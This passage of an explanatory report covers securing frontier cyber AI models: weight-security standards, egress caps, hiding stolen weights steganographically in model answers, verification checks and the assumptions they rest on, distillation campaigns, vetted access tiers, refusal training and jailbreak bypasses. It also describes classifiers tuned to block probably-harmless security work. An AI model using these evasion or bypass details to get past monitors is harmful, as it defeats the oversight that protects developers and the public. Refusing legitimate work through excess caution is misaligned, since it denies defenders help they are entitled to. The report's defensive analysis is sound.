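- **Software:** Federal agencies would help companies find flaws in their code, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite it or prove it secure.
- **Staff:** Federal agencies would develop screening for people with sensitive access. Nevo cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent.
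- **Facilities:** The government would start with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them from scratch. It would then build full-size SL5 data centres with private partners.
- **Testing and intelligence:** The NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command would attack important AI systems every three months in realistic exercises. Intelligence agencies would also warn companies about threats.

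The pilot sites could be useful before the rest is ready. If a company discovered after training that a model was more dangerous than expected, it could move the weights to one of these sites. The move would not undo an earlier theft, and it would offer little protection unless the company deleted its other copies.

Nevo estimates that the full-size data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The estimate does not separate the cost of security from the cost of the buildings and computers, which an ordinary data centre would need too. The government would own the sites and run them with private partners, as it does the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Companies would get protection they could not provide alone, but would have to keep their most valuable models on government property.

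How much this security would slow researchers down is even less certain. Thiergart expects the strict compartments common in government programmes to reduce productivity so much that AI companies could not accept them. In a 2026 conference talk, *So you think you can airgap? (No.)*, Anthropic's Ziyad Edher described ways to protect weights when remote research makes a true air gap impractical. Anthropic has since built isolated prototypes to measure the slowdown, but neither it nor the task force has published a figure. A company that fears theft might accept a small slowdown, but a large one could put it months behind its rivals.

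### Could the public use a model hosted this way?

A company could not sell access to a model inside the SL5 network through an ordinary website or API, because the draft forbids outside connections. A customer's request would count as external data and need screening before it could enter. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether models could still answer requests at SL5 at all.

If a company kept one copy of a model inside an air-gapped network and served customers from another copy outside, a thief would target the outside copy, and the expensive network would do little to keep the weights secret. Putting only Mythos 5 behind an air gap would fail because the public Fable 5 shares its weights. The company would have to offer the public a different, less capable model.

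A model hosted without a live connection to the outside could still serve some customers. A software maker could send in its code on a drive and receive a report on the flaws a few days later. This arrangement suits searching for flaws better than conversation, because a search can take many hours and the report is small. But staff would have to screen the code for hidden instructions and check each report before releasing it, which would limit the number of customers. Vetted users could also work at terminals inside the secure rooms, much as government researchers use OpenAI's o3 on a classified network at Los Alamos.

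The task force is looking for a way of hosting models that is closer to normal service. In an online exchange, a critic, jesse__, argued that locking up a model's weights is futile because attackers can always learn about the model by using it. Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the draft, replied that this is why some of the work no longer assumes unrestricted API access. The task force is experimenting with gateways that are air-gapped or let very little data through.

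The critic's argument applies better to distillation than to theft. A rival can learn a lot from a model's answers, but it needs many of them and usually ends up with an imperfect imitation, while a thief who takes the weights has the model itself. A very narrow gateway would make both distillation and theft harder. It would also slow down legitimate customers, and any gateway with a live outside connection would break the air gap that the current draft requires.

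## Can limits on outgoing data stop a model from being copied?

A model's weights are far larger than its answers, so a company can put a hard cap on how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights and still let answers out. Under this cap, called an egress limit, copying the weights would take so long that the company would have time to discover the theft. If the cap is built into the hardware, an intruder cannot reprogram it. The SL5 draft and Anthropic's ASL-3 controls both include an egress limit.

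### How long would a theft take?

The calculation is simple:

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ (compression factor × bits per second)

The 8 converts bytes to bits, and the compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the file before sending it. As an illustration, suppose the weights fill 1 terabyte and the cap is 1 megabit per second. The theft would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. Fourfold compression would shorten it to about 23 days.

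| What leaves (illustrative) | Data sent | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, uncompressed | 1 terabyte | 93 days |
| The weights, compressed 4-fold | 250 gigabytes | 23 days |
| The weights, compressed 16-fold | 63 gigabytes | 6 days |
| The weights, compressed 100-fold | 10 gigabytes | 22 hours |
| A billion tokens of answers | 4 gigabytes | 9 hours |
| One exploit | 20 kilobytes | 0.16 seconds |

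The compression factor is the hardest number to estimate. Companies already shrink models two- to fourfold to run them more cheaply, but those models still have to answer questions quickly. A thief can compress a model further, accept a file that barely works, and repair it later with extra training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model, by reducing its 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits each to an average of 1.15. After extra training on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the text used to build the model, its score on a broad multiple-choice exam had fallen only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although the bit counts give about 14.

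A model with 7 billion weights did worse when compressed to about a tenth of its original size. Its score on the same exam fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, though it received only a twentieth as much repair training. Brown and colleagues think much larger models might shrink 100-fold or more, because the numerical error in a 70-billion-weight model stayed low even at 160-fold, but they did not test whether that model still worked. A security team should probably plan for 16-fold compression and treat 100-fold as a possibility. These factors assume the weights start at 16 bits each, so a thief who finds weights already cut to 8 or 4 bits can't shrink them by as much.

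The limit must also cover every copy of the weights. An intruder who controlled ten sites, each with its own 1-megabit cap, could take a tenth of the file from each and finish in 9 days instead of 93. Encrypted backups need the same limit, because someone who already had one would need to steal only the key, which is tiny.

Slowing a theft helps only if the copying then takes longer than the company needs to notice it, or longer than the model stays valuable to the thief. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, point out that a theft lasting days or weeks gives security staff a chance to intervene, while one lasting many months may yield a model no longer worth having. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability, which gives a rough idea of how long a stolen model stays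 valuable. If a thief could compress a 1-terabyte model 16-fold, the company would have to cap outgoing data at about 28 kilobits per second to make the theft take seven months. That cap allows about 860 tokens of text a second, which might be enough for a small research group but not for a public service.

### Why a busy service is different

Thiergart and colleagues state that their cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary. Otherwise a company needs other controls. A popular commercial service can easily fail this condition. If it sends out a trillion tokens a day, at about 4 bytes each, that is 4 terabytes, four times the size of the weights in the example. The cap would have to allow at least 370 megabits per second, and at that speed an attacker could copy out the uncompressed weights in six hours.

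The company can reduce the traffic somewhat. The SL5 draft suggests removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. Brown and colleagues cite a proposal by Greenblatt to compress the answers. They also suggest separating the machines that run the language model from those that produce images or speech, because images and speech take up far more data than text.

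To use all 370 megabits, an intruder would have to replace every customer's answer, and people would notice. A careful thief would instead use steganography, hiding the data inside ordinary-looking answers sent to accounts the thief controls. Brown and colleagues estimate how long this might take for a model of 1.8 trillion weights, roughly the size they assume for GPT-4. At the upper end of their assumptions, the thief has 200,000 accounts, each receives ten pages of text a day, and a tenth of that text can carry hidden data.

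On those figures, stealing the uncompressed weights would take about 6,000 days, and stealing weights compressed 32-fold would take about 190. If the company had a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing the theft each day, the thief would have about a 0.25% chance of success without compression and an 83% chance with it. If each account also received one image a day, stealing the compressed weights would take less than four days. But compression close to that level lowered the small Qwen model's exam score by about eight percentage points.

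A limit on outgoing data does nothing useful to stop an exploit from leaking. A 20-kilobyte exploit passes through the 1-megabit-per-second cap in under a fifth of a second. To delay it for a full day, the company would need a cap below 2 bits per second, which would let hardly any other answers out.

### Checking answers for hidden data

Rinberg and colleagues propose a way to make steganography much slower. A language model chooses each token partly by using random numbers, which normally come from a starting value called a seed. A second machine with the same model, request and seed can repeat the calculation and make almost the same choices. A compromised server that hides data in its answers must sometimes pick a token that an uncompromised server would not have picked.

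The company logs each request, its answer and the random seed. A separate, isolated machine recomputes a random sample of the answers with a trusted copy of the model. It scores each token by how likely an honest run was to produce it, and security staff investigate when too many tokens have low scores.

The two machines will not always produce the same output, even when nobody has tampered with them. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and the order can change with the number of customers using the system. When two tokens are almost tied, that small difference can change which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same request and seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times. At about 95% of the positions they examined, all the answers that had matched up to that point continued with the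 same token. At most of the other positions, the answers split between two tokens. A small Llama model running on their own equipment was more consistent, at 99.8%.

A thief can still hide data in these near-ties, because the checker has to accept either token. But the number of acceptable tokens puts a ceiling on how much:

hidden bits per token = log₂(number of tokens the checker would accept)

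If a check accepts only one token at some point in an answer, a thief can't hide any data in that token. If it accepts two, the thief can hide at most one bit, and if it accepts eight, at most three. Without a check, the thief could choose from the model's whole vocabulary and hide about 16 bits per token. Adding up these limits across an answer gives the most data that any scheme could hide in it, including schemes nobody has invented yet.

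Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 500 requests that people had sent to chatbots. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the capacity for hidden data by more than 99.5%, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. In their example, a thief could steal a 1-terabyte model with about a terabyte of daily traffic in a day without the check, but would need more than 200 days with it. The check was slightly less effective on long requests of up to 12,000 tokens.

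The safety margin looks smaller for the trillion-token service, where half a percent of 4 terabytes is 20 gigabytes a day. An intruder who could use every answer would need at least 50 days to send the uncompressed weights, but only about three with 16-fold compression. Few intruders could collect every customer's answers, so the actual time should be longer. Still, a company would want to combine the check with an egress limit and a cap on how much any one customer can receive.

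False alarms are another difficulty. The paper gives their rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. Even at the lower rate, checking a trillion tokens would wrongly flag 100 million. Staff would have to combine the scores for each account, machine or period and look for patterns. Rinberg and colleagues let the company choose how to group the scores, because a thief might put all the stolen data in one account's answers or spread it across many accounts.

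Checking should take only a modest amount of computing. The checker already has the finished answer, so it can process all the tokens at once, which is typically 3 to 10 times faster than producing them one after another. It also needs to check only a random sample of answers. If 1% of answers carried hidden data, a sample of 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 would have the same chance of including at least 100. Cryptographic proofs could provide a similar check without a trusted second machine, but they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token on models the size of Llama 2.

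Checking a sample of answers after they are sent can reveal a theft, but it can't bring back the data. The company could instead hold back every answer until it passed a check, but this would require more checking and make customers wait.

The method also depends on several assumptions:

- The checking machine is honest, and nobody can use it to steal the weights.
- The log is complete, and an intruder cannot change it.
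- The intruder cannot predict which answers the machine will check.
- The intruder cannot choose or influence the seeds.
- Every outgoing message answers a real request, and no data leaks by another route, such as the timing of answers.

These assumptions are hard to meet once an intruder has taken over a company's servers, and the intruder would probably try to reach the checking machine next. But that machine is easier to protect. It doesn't have to be fast and needs to send out little more than a verdict, so a company could keep it almost entirely disconnected.

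The tests also left out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service. A small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Some versions of this method would require the checker to accept more tokens, leaving more room for hidden data. Rinberg and colleagues present their proposal as one part of a move from SL3 to SL4. One of them works at Anthropic, which has its own project for checking that outputs come from a particular set of weights.

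Brown and colleagues studied changes to the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made its weights only 3 to 10% harder to compress. Constantly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together, worked better against an unprepared thief, but a skilled one could undo part of it. Their most promising option was a hidden mark recording when and where a copy was in use. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived ordinary further training, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. Such a mark cannot prevent a theft, though it could help a company prove that a rival's model was stolen and find out which site it came from.

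### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, which trains a new model on a stronger one's answers, gets around all of these defences because the answers are genuine and the customer is supposed to receive them. A billion tokens of answers would get through the 1-megabit cap in nine hours and would make up a thousandth of a busy service's daily traffic.

The new model learns what the answers show, such as how to solve a certain type of coding problem or plan a long task. It can learn more if the answers include the original model's reasoning. It doesn't receive the original's weights or architecture, and it cannot directly imitate a skill that never appears in the answers. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models typically perform much worse than the originals, though the research they cite dates from 2023 and 2024.

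A distiller also needs a good model to start from. Brown and colleagues did not test distillation, but their compression experiment shows how little a billion tokens of training can do without one. They trained a model that started from random weights on the same billion tokens as the compressed model, and it still scored no better than chance on the exam.

Distillation could transfer much less exploit-writing skill than theft of the weights, because a distiller sees only the answers that the safeguard classifiers let through. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, trained that model partly on answers from Claude Fable 5, according to a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026. Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models in exploit writing. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but stricter classifiers, which may have kept that skill out of Kimi K3's training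 data. Kimi K3 may also have trailed because Moonshot had too little computing power or concentrated on other skills.

### The evidence of large-scale distillation

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation campaigns in February 2026. Google described one that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

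*Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* reports that MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on coding and using software tools, while DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning.

The September advisory added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. According to the agencies, the six companies took their billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies reached the models directly, through cloud providers and through resellers that hide their customers' identities. The advisory lists the skills sought by DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun, which include software engineering, mathematics, legal work and customer service, but not exploit writing.

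Some of the dates in the advisory conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in early 2025, and GPT-5 didn't come out until August of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have combined several campaigns in one list.

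Chinese sources also show that the practice is widespread. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

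In talks with the US in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. American companies do routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and US agencies call the technique legitimate. The American complaint is about how the Chinese companies got the answers. Anthropic says they used fraudulent accounts and broke its terms of service and regional restrictions.

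### How much does distillation explain?

The US agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one of several factors.

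How much a model gains from distilled data depends on more than the amount. Alibaba trained its Qwen2 models on 7 trillion tokens, so even 50 billion distilled tokens would be less than 1% of the total. But a small number of excellent examples late in training can matter far more than the same amount of ordinary web text. The agencies argue that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the true cost of the data DeepSeek distilled. Even if they are right, the companies still had to build a capable model for that data to improve.

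How much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation affects how much an American company gains by guarding its weights. If distillation explains most of it, the Chinese companies can keep following closely without breaking into a data centre, but they depend on continued access to the American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, made a similar argument in April, when the government accused Chinese companies of distillation. He expects the abilities of distilled models to hold up less well as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If the Chinese companies' own research matters more, cutting off their access would slow them down less.

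### Defences against distillation

A company can make distillation slower and more expensive by limiting how much each customer can query the model. It can also withhold information that ordinary users don't need, such as the model's reasoning or the exact probability of each token. Rinberg and colleagues also recommend restricting the settings that let customers vary the model's answers. These measures affect legitimate researchers and large customers too.

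AI companies can try to detect copying by looking for behaviour that few ordinary customers show. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance and for cheap subscriptions with as much traffic as a large business. A distiller can spread its requests over more accounts and several AI companies, so the agencies also want AI developers, cloud providers and resellers to compare what they see.

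Their most contentious recommendation is to subtly make the answers sent to suspected distillers less useful for training. This could work without alerting the copier, although the agencies report that some companies already test the quality of the answers for signs of such countermeasures. It could also harm a wrongly suspected customer. For example, a hospital using a model to look for flaws in its software could miss a serious one because the provider had deliberately made the answer worse.

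There is little public evidence of how well any of this works. Anthropic's February report shows that a company can identify a campaign, but the three developers had already obtained 16 million exchanges by then. Lawfare doubted that the White House's plan against distillation would worry Chinese AI companies much. Moonshot's case supports that doubt. Anthropic publicly accused the company in February, so it already knew to look for Moonshot when Fable 5 came out in June. If the September advisory is right, Moonshot still collected a significant amount of data from the new model.

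## Who may use these models, and how are their outputs controlled?

In April 2026 Anthropic let about 50 organisations use Mythos Preview. By November, an independent security researcher with a paid subscription and a passport could apply to use its successor, Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic aimed to reply within two days. OpenAI has similarly widened access to its cyber models. Both companies now rely less on limiting how many people can use these models and more on checking users' identities, blocking some answers and monitoring approved users.

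### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). They were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and to share what they learned where possible. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

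In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing, after each had met its security requirements. The new members included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly got access too (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). By June the original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

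Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). With it, a bank could find flaws in its own systems before criminals did. Anthropic, a private company, consulted the US government but largely decided for itself which organisations could defend themselves first and which had to wait.

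### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

The limits on access failed on the first day. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a group in a private online chat had gained access on 7 April and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and one anonymous source. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

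According to The Next Web, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and said it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment. The details about the contractor's employee and the guessed location came from Bloomberg, and Anthropic's statement did not confirm them.

For two weeks, people Anthropic had not approved could send requests to the model, though they did not obtain its weights. Anthropic's wording suggests that it learned of this from the press. The group reportedly avoided cybersecurity work, so monitoring for attacks would have had little to detect. A spy using the model for cybersecurity, its most valuable skill, would have run a greater risk of being noticed.

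Better protection for the weights would not have kept the group out. An isolated network with guarded terminals probably would have, but it would also have shut out most Glasswing partners, who reach the model through ordinary commercial cloud services. Less burdensome measures, such as accepting requests only from approved devices and replacing login credentials often, might have been enough. Anthropic now asks for both from customers who want its less restricted models, but those requirements apply to customers, and this group got in through a supplier.

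### One model under two names

On 9 June Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale and gave Glasswing members Mythos 5, the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted. It has kept this arrangement through versions 5.1 and 5.2.

The price has fallen as access has widened. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once a partner's free credits ran out. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

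To sell one model this way, Anthropic must know who each customer is. When the US government barred foreign nationals from both models in June, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended everyone's access until the government lifted the order (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

### Anthropic's three tiers

Since 6 October, security professionals have applied for access to Mythos through a formal three-tier scheme, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Each tier covers the Mythos models and the cheaper Opus and Sonnet models, but loosens the cyber safeguards by a different amount.

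| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
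| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual must show a government photo ID and describe the work, and may have to take a live selfie. To get Red Team Access, a firm that tests other companies' security needs outside proof of its competence, such as an accreditation or public credit for a flaw it found. A smaller firm can instead show that it has existed for a year, employs at least two certified testers and has done similar work recently. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. Glasswing's members moved into that tier without a new review for the models they already used.

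Applicants must also protect their own accounts. At the lowest tier, they need multifactor login and must replace their API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic will ban long-lived keys and require phishing-resistant login. The two higher tiers already require phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network connections and background checks on staff. Applicants attest that they have these controls, which is weaker assurance than an inspection. Their contractors could also be a weak point, as Anthropic's were in April.

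Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they are more likely to pass the capability on or put it to another use. It considers the risk that a government could force an applicant to hand over access. Some activities are prohibited in every tier, including extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data.

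Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees a breach of its policies. If an organisation using Anthropic's API console exceeds its user limit in the two higher tiers, all its workspaces automatically lose their special access until it is back under the limit.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began vetting cyber users two months before Glasswing, when it published *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026) alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. At first, individuals went through an automated identity check and a limited number of organisations joined as partners. OpenAI then opened the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams and released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained to refuse security work less often, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

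An example that OpenAI published for GPT-5.5 shows the difference. A user asks for an exploit for a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The standard service blocks the conversation or offers defensive help, such as a scanner that finds vulnerable versions. For an approved user, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

In August OpenAI split the scheme, now also called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general-purpose models with looser safeguards. Daybreak Red adds models trained for cyber work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and signed legal statements as conditions. Since 1 September, individuals have also had to log in with a hardware security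 key.

To measure how much each tier unlocks, OpenAI used a set of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% under Daybreak Red. On other tasks, Blue allows much more than the public service. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra completed 2.4% of tasks involving proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real, with standard access and 92% under Blue. On simulated attacks of the kind companies commission to test their defences, its score rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

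The model is the same, so nearly all of that difference comes from the user's approved status. An approved account is therefore valuable to steal or borrow. OpenAI's list of threats includes compromised trusted accounts and approved users who exceed their permissions.

By September, 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. These users included defence organisations and police agencies, the customers Anthropic is most cautious about. OpenAI has since offered $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers.

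Google also puts its most cyber-capable configuration behind a separate access tier, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the analyst firm Futurum Group. It is less clear how Google vets users and what it logs.

### Refusal training

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, including disguised ones. OpenAI tested Astra's refusals with prompts that other AI models had written to trick it. Half came from an attacking model that was not used in Astra's training. With its other safeguards switched off, Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

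But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give roughly even odds of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and most attackers are less skilled than OpenAI's test models, but the risk from repeated attempts is why no company relies on refusals alone. For accounts it considers risky, OpenAI can also make Astra refuse most requests that could serve either attack or defence.

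Refusal training is the only one of these controls that is part of the weights. A stolen copy would still have it, but a thief with the right skills could remove it with further training.

### Safeguard classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers check what users ask Fable and what it writes. They block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching a program for flaws. As a safety margin, they also block some requests that are probably harmless, so if someone narrowly evades the classifiers, the answer they get is more likely to be harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

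OpenAI screens conversations in two stages. A fast classifier scans every conversation for cyber and biological topics and passes anything relevant to a slower reasoning model, which determines whether to block the answer. In riskier settings, another classifier monitors Astra's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests harmful output is coming, the answer pauses for a further check.

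Safeguards this cautious also block legitimate users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct decisions and covers biology, chemistry and distillation as well as hacking, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions the classifiers wrongly interrupted. Security professionals are probably interrupted much more often than average, since so much of their work resembles an attack. Astra's 2.4% completion rate for proof-of-concept exploits gives some idea of how little of this work an unapproved defender can do.

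### How well do the safeguards hold?

Testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a programme that paid for successful bypasses. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. An outside partner tried single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, some of them combined with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none. However, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief early test. A short test by government specialists may be better evidence of the threat from a state than many hours of testing by volunteers.

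Three days after Fable 5's launch, a narrower bypass led to the US order that took both models offline. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight succeeded. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the result is good evidence that bypassing the classifier had not released Fable 5's most dangerous skills.

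Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed with Anthropic that both were extremely strong.

In OpenAI's tests of Astra, automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. One part of this work used about 200,000 hours of processor time. Four outside firms found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt. OpenAI's own searches also had access to Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which may explain why they found more. An intruder who stole those rules would have some of the same advantage.

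Companies do not yet agree on how to grade a jailbreak. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale is based on how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale might have helped in June, when the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious Amazon's finding was.

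### Rerouting to a weaker model

When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about hacking, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user got a notice. A programmer flagged by mistake therefore still got help. This makes a large safety margin more acceptable, because a false alarm somewhat lowers the quality of the answer but doesn't block it.

The dangerous request still reaches a capable model, Opus 4.8, although it is much weaker than Mythos 5 at hacking and has its own cyber safeguards. The arrangement will need regular attention because the fallback will get better at hacking as each new model becomes the fallback for its successor.

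### Logs and account bans

Some attacks are visible only across many requests, because a user can split a job into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several days or accounts. Anthropic therefore keeps all prompts to and answers from Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, including those that pass through other companies' clouds. It logs each time an employee views this data and does not use it for training.

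Some customers are exempt from data retention when they use Mythos, so Anthropic cannot go back through their conversations to look for a slow or scattered attack. Anthropic plans to close much of this gap with a system that runs automated checks on logs stored in the customer's own cloud, but the system is not yet generally available.

Keeping logs also creates a new target. Thirty days of conversations with Mythos would contain details of many unfixed flaws, along with working exploits for some of them. An intruder could do considerable damage with those logs alone, and they would be a much smaller file to copy than the weights. Any standard for hosting these models should cover the logs too.

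OpenAI responds to suspicious accounts in steps. It can monitor an account more closely, apply stricter blocking, ask the user to apply for trusted access, remove advanced cyber features, or ban the account. A business that builds a product on OpenAI's API can attach an identifier to each of its users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the others. OpenAI calls account enforcement a coarse tool because useful defensive work can look suspicious. Banned users also keep any exploits they have already saved.

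### Giving customers only the finished result

In August Anthropic began to offer some customers the results of Mythos 5's work without letting them talk to the model. Its Claude Security product scans a company's code and returns a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix, but the customer cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model directly.

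Security firms can sell similar services with Anthropic's permission. In a managed service, the firm's staff run the model and review the results, and the customer never sees the raw output. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products that customers can use without directing the model. It does not yet allow products that let customers write their own prompts to a model with loosened safeguards.

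This is probably the best way to help a hospital or water company that has no exploit specialists, because such an organization mainly needs to know what to fix. The approach reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. A detailed description of a flaw gives an attacker much of what they need to write an exploit, and anyone can download open-source code and submit it for scanning as if it were their own. Anthropic intends the product for code the customer owns, so its safety depends partly on how well Anthropic can verify ownership.

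### Flaws without a patch

Security researchers normally report a flaw privately to the software's maker and publish the details once a patch exists, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI follow it for the flaws their models find. In April Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of documents describing many of the unpatched flaws it had found. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. Nobody can recover the document from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had the finding in April.

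OpenAI withheld the product names, configurations and exploit methods for flaws that Astra found during testing. When GPT-5.6-Cyber found two flaws in the program that runs web-page code in Chrome, OpenAI's researchers checked them and reported them to Google. OpenAI described the more serious one publicly after Google fixed it.

Models find flaws faster than people can repair them. In Patch the Planet, a project OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits, experts check a model's findings before they go to open-source maintainers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 1,885 issues across 65 projects, 661 patches and 458 patches that maintainers have accepted. Some of the issues may be harmless, and one patch may fix several, but many were probably still unrepaired.

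Each flaw has to be kept secret until it is repaired, and every scan adds more to the list. The Cloud Security Alliance and two other industry groups expect attackers using AI to outpace defenders' patching in the near term, according to CyberScoop. A company that finds thousands of flaws for defensive purposes could therefore end up with a collection that a spy agency would want.

Customers' own findings are harder to control. Anthropic's required security measures cover customers' accounts, devices, networks and staff, but they do not include rules for how to store an exploit, who else in the company may see it or when to delete it.

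### How this compares with classified information

Some of these controls resemble government practice. Anthropic tells customers to give each tier only to staff whose work requires it, which is a version of the need-to-know rule. In the two higher tiers, a customer may add only members of the team named in its application. The staff review in a managed service resembles government review of material before release. Coordinated disclosure resembles declassification, except that the secrecy is meant to end when a patch comes out, not when an official decides the danger has passed.

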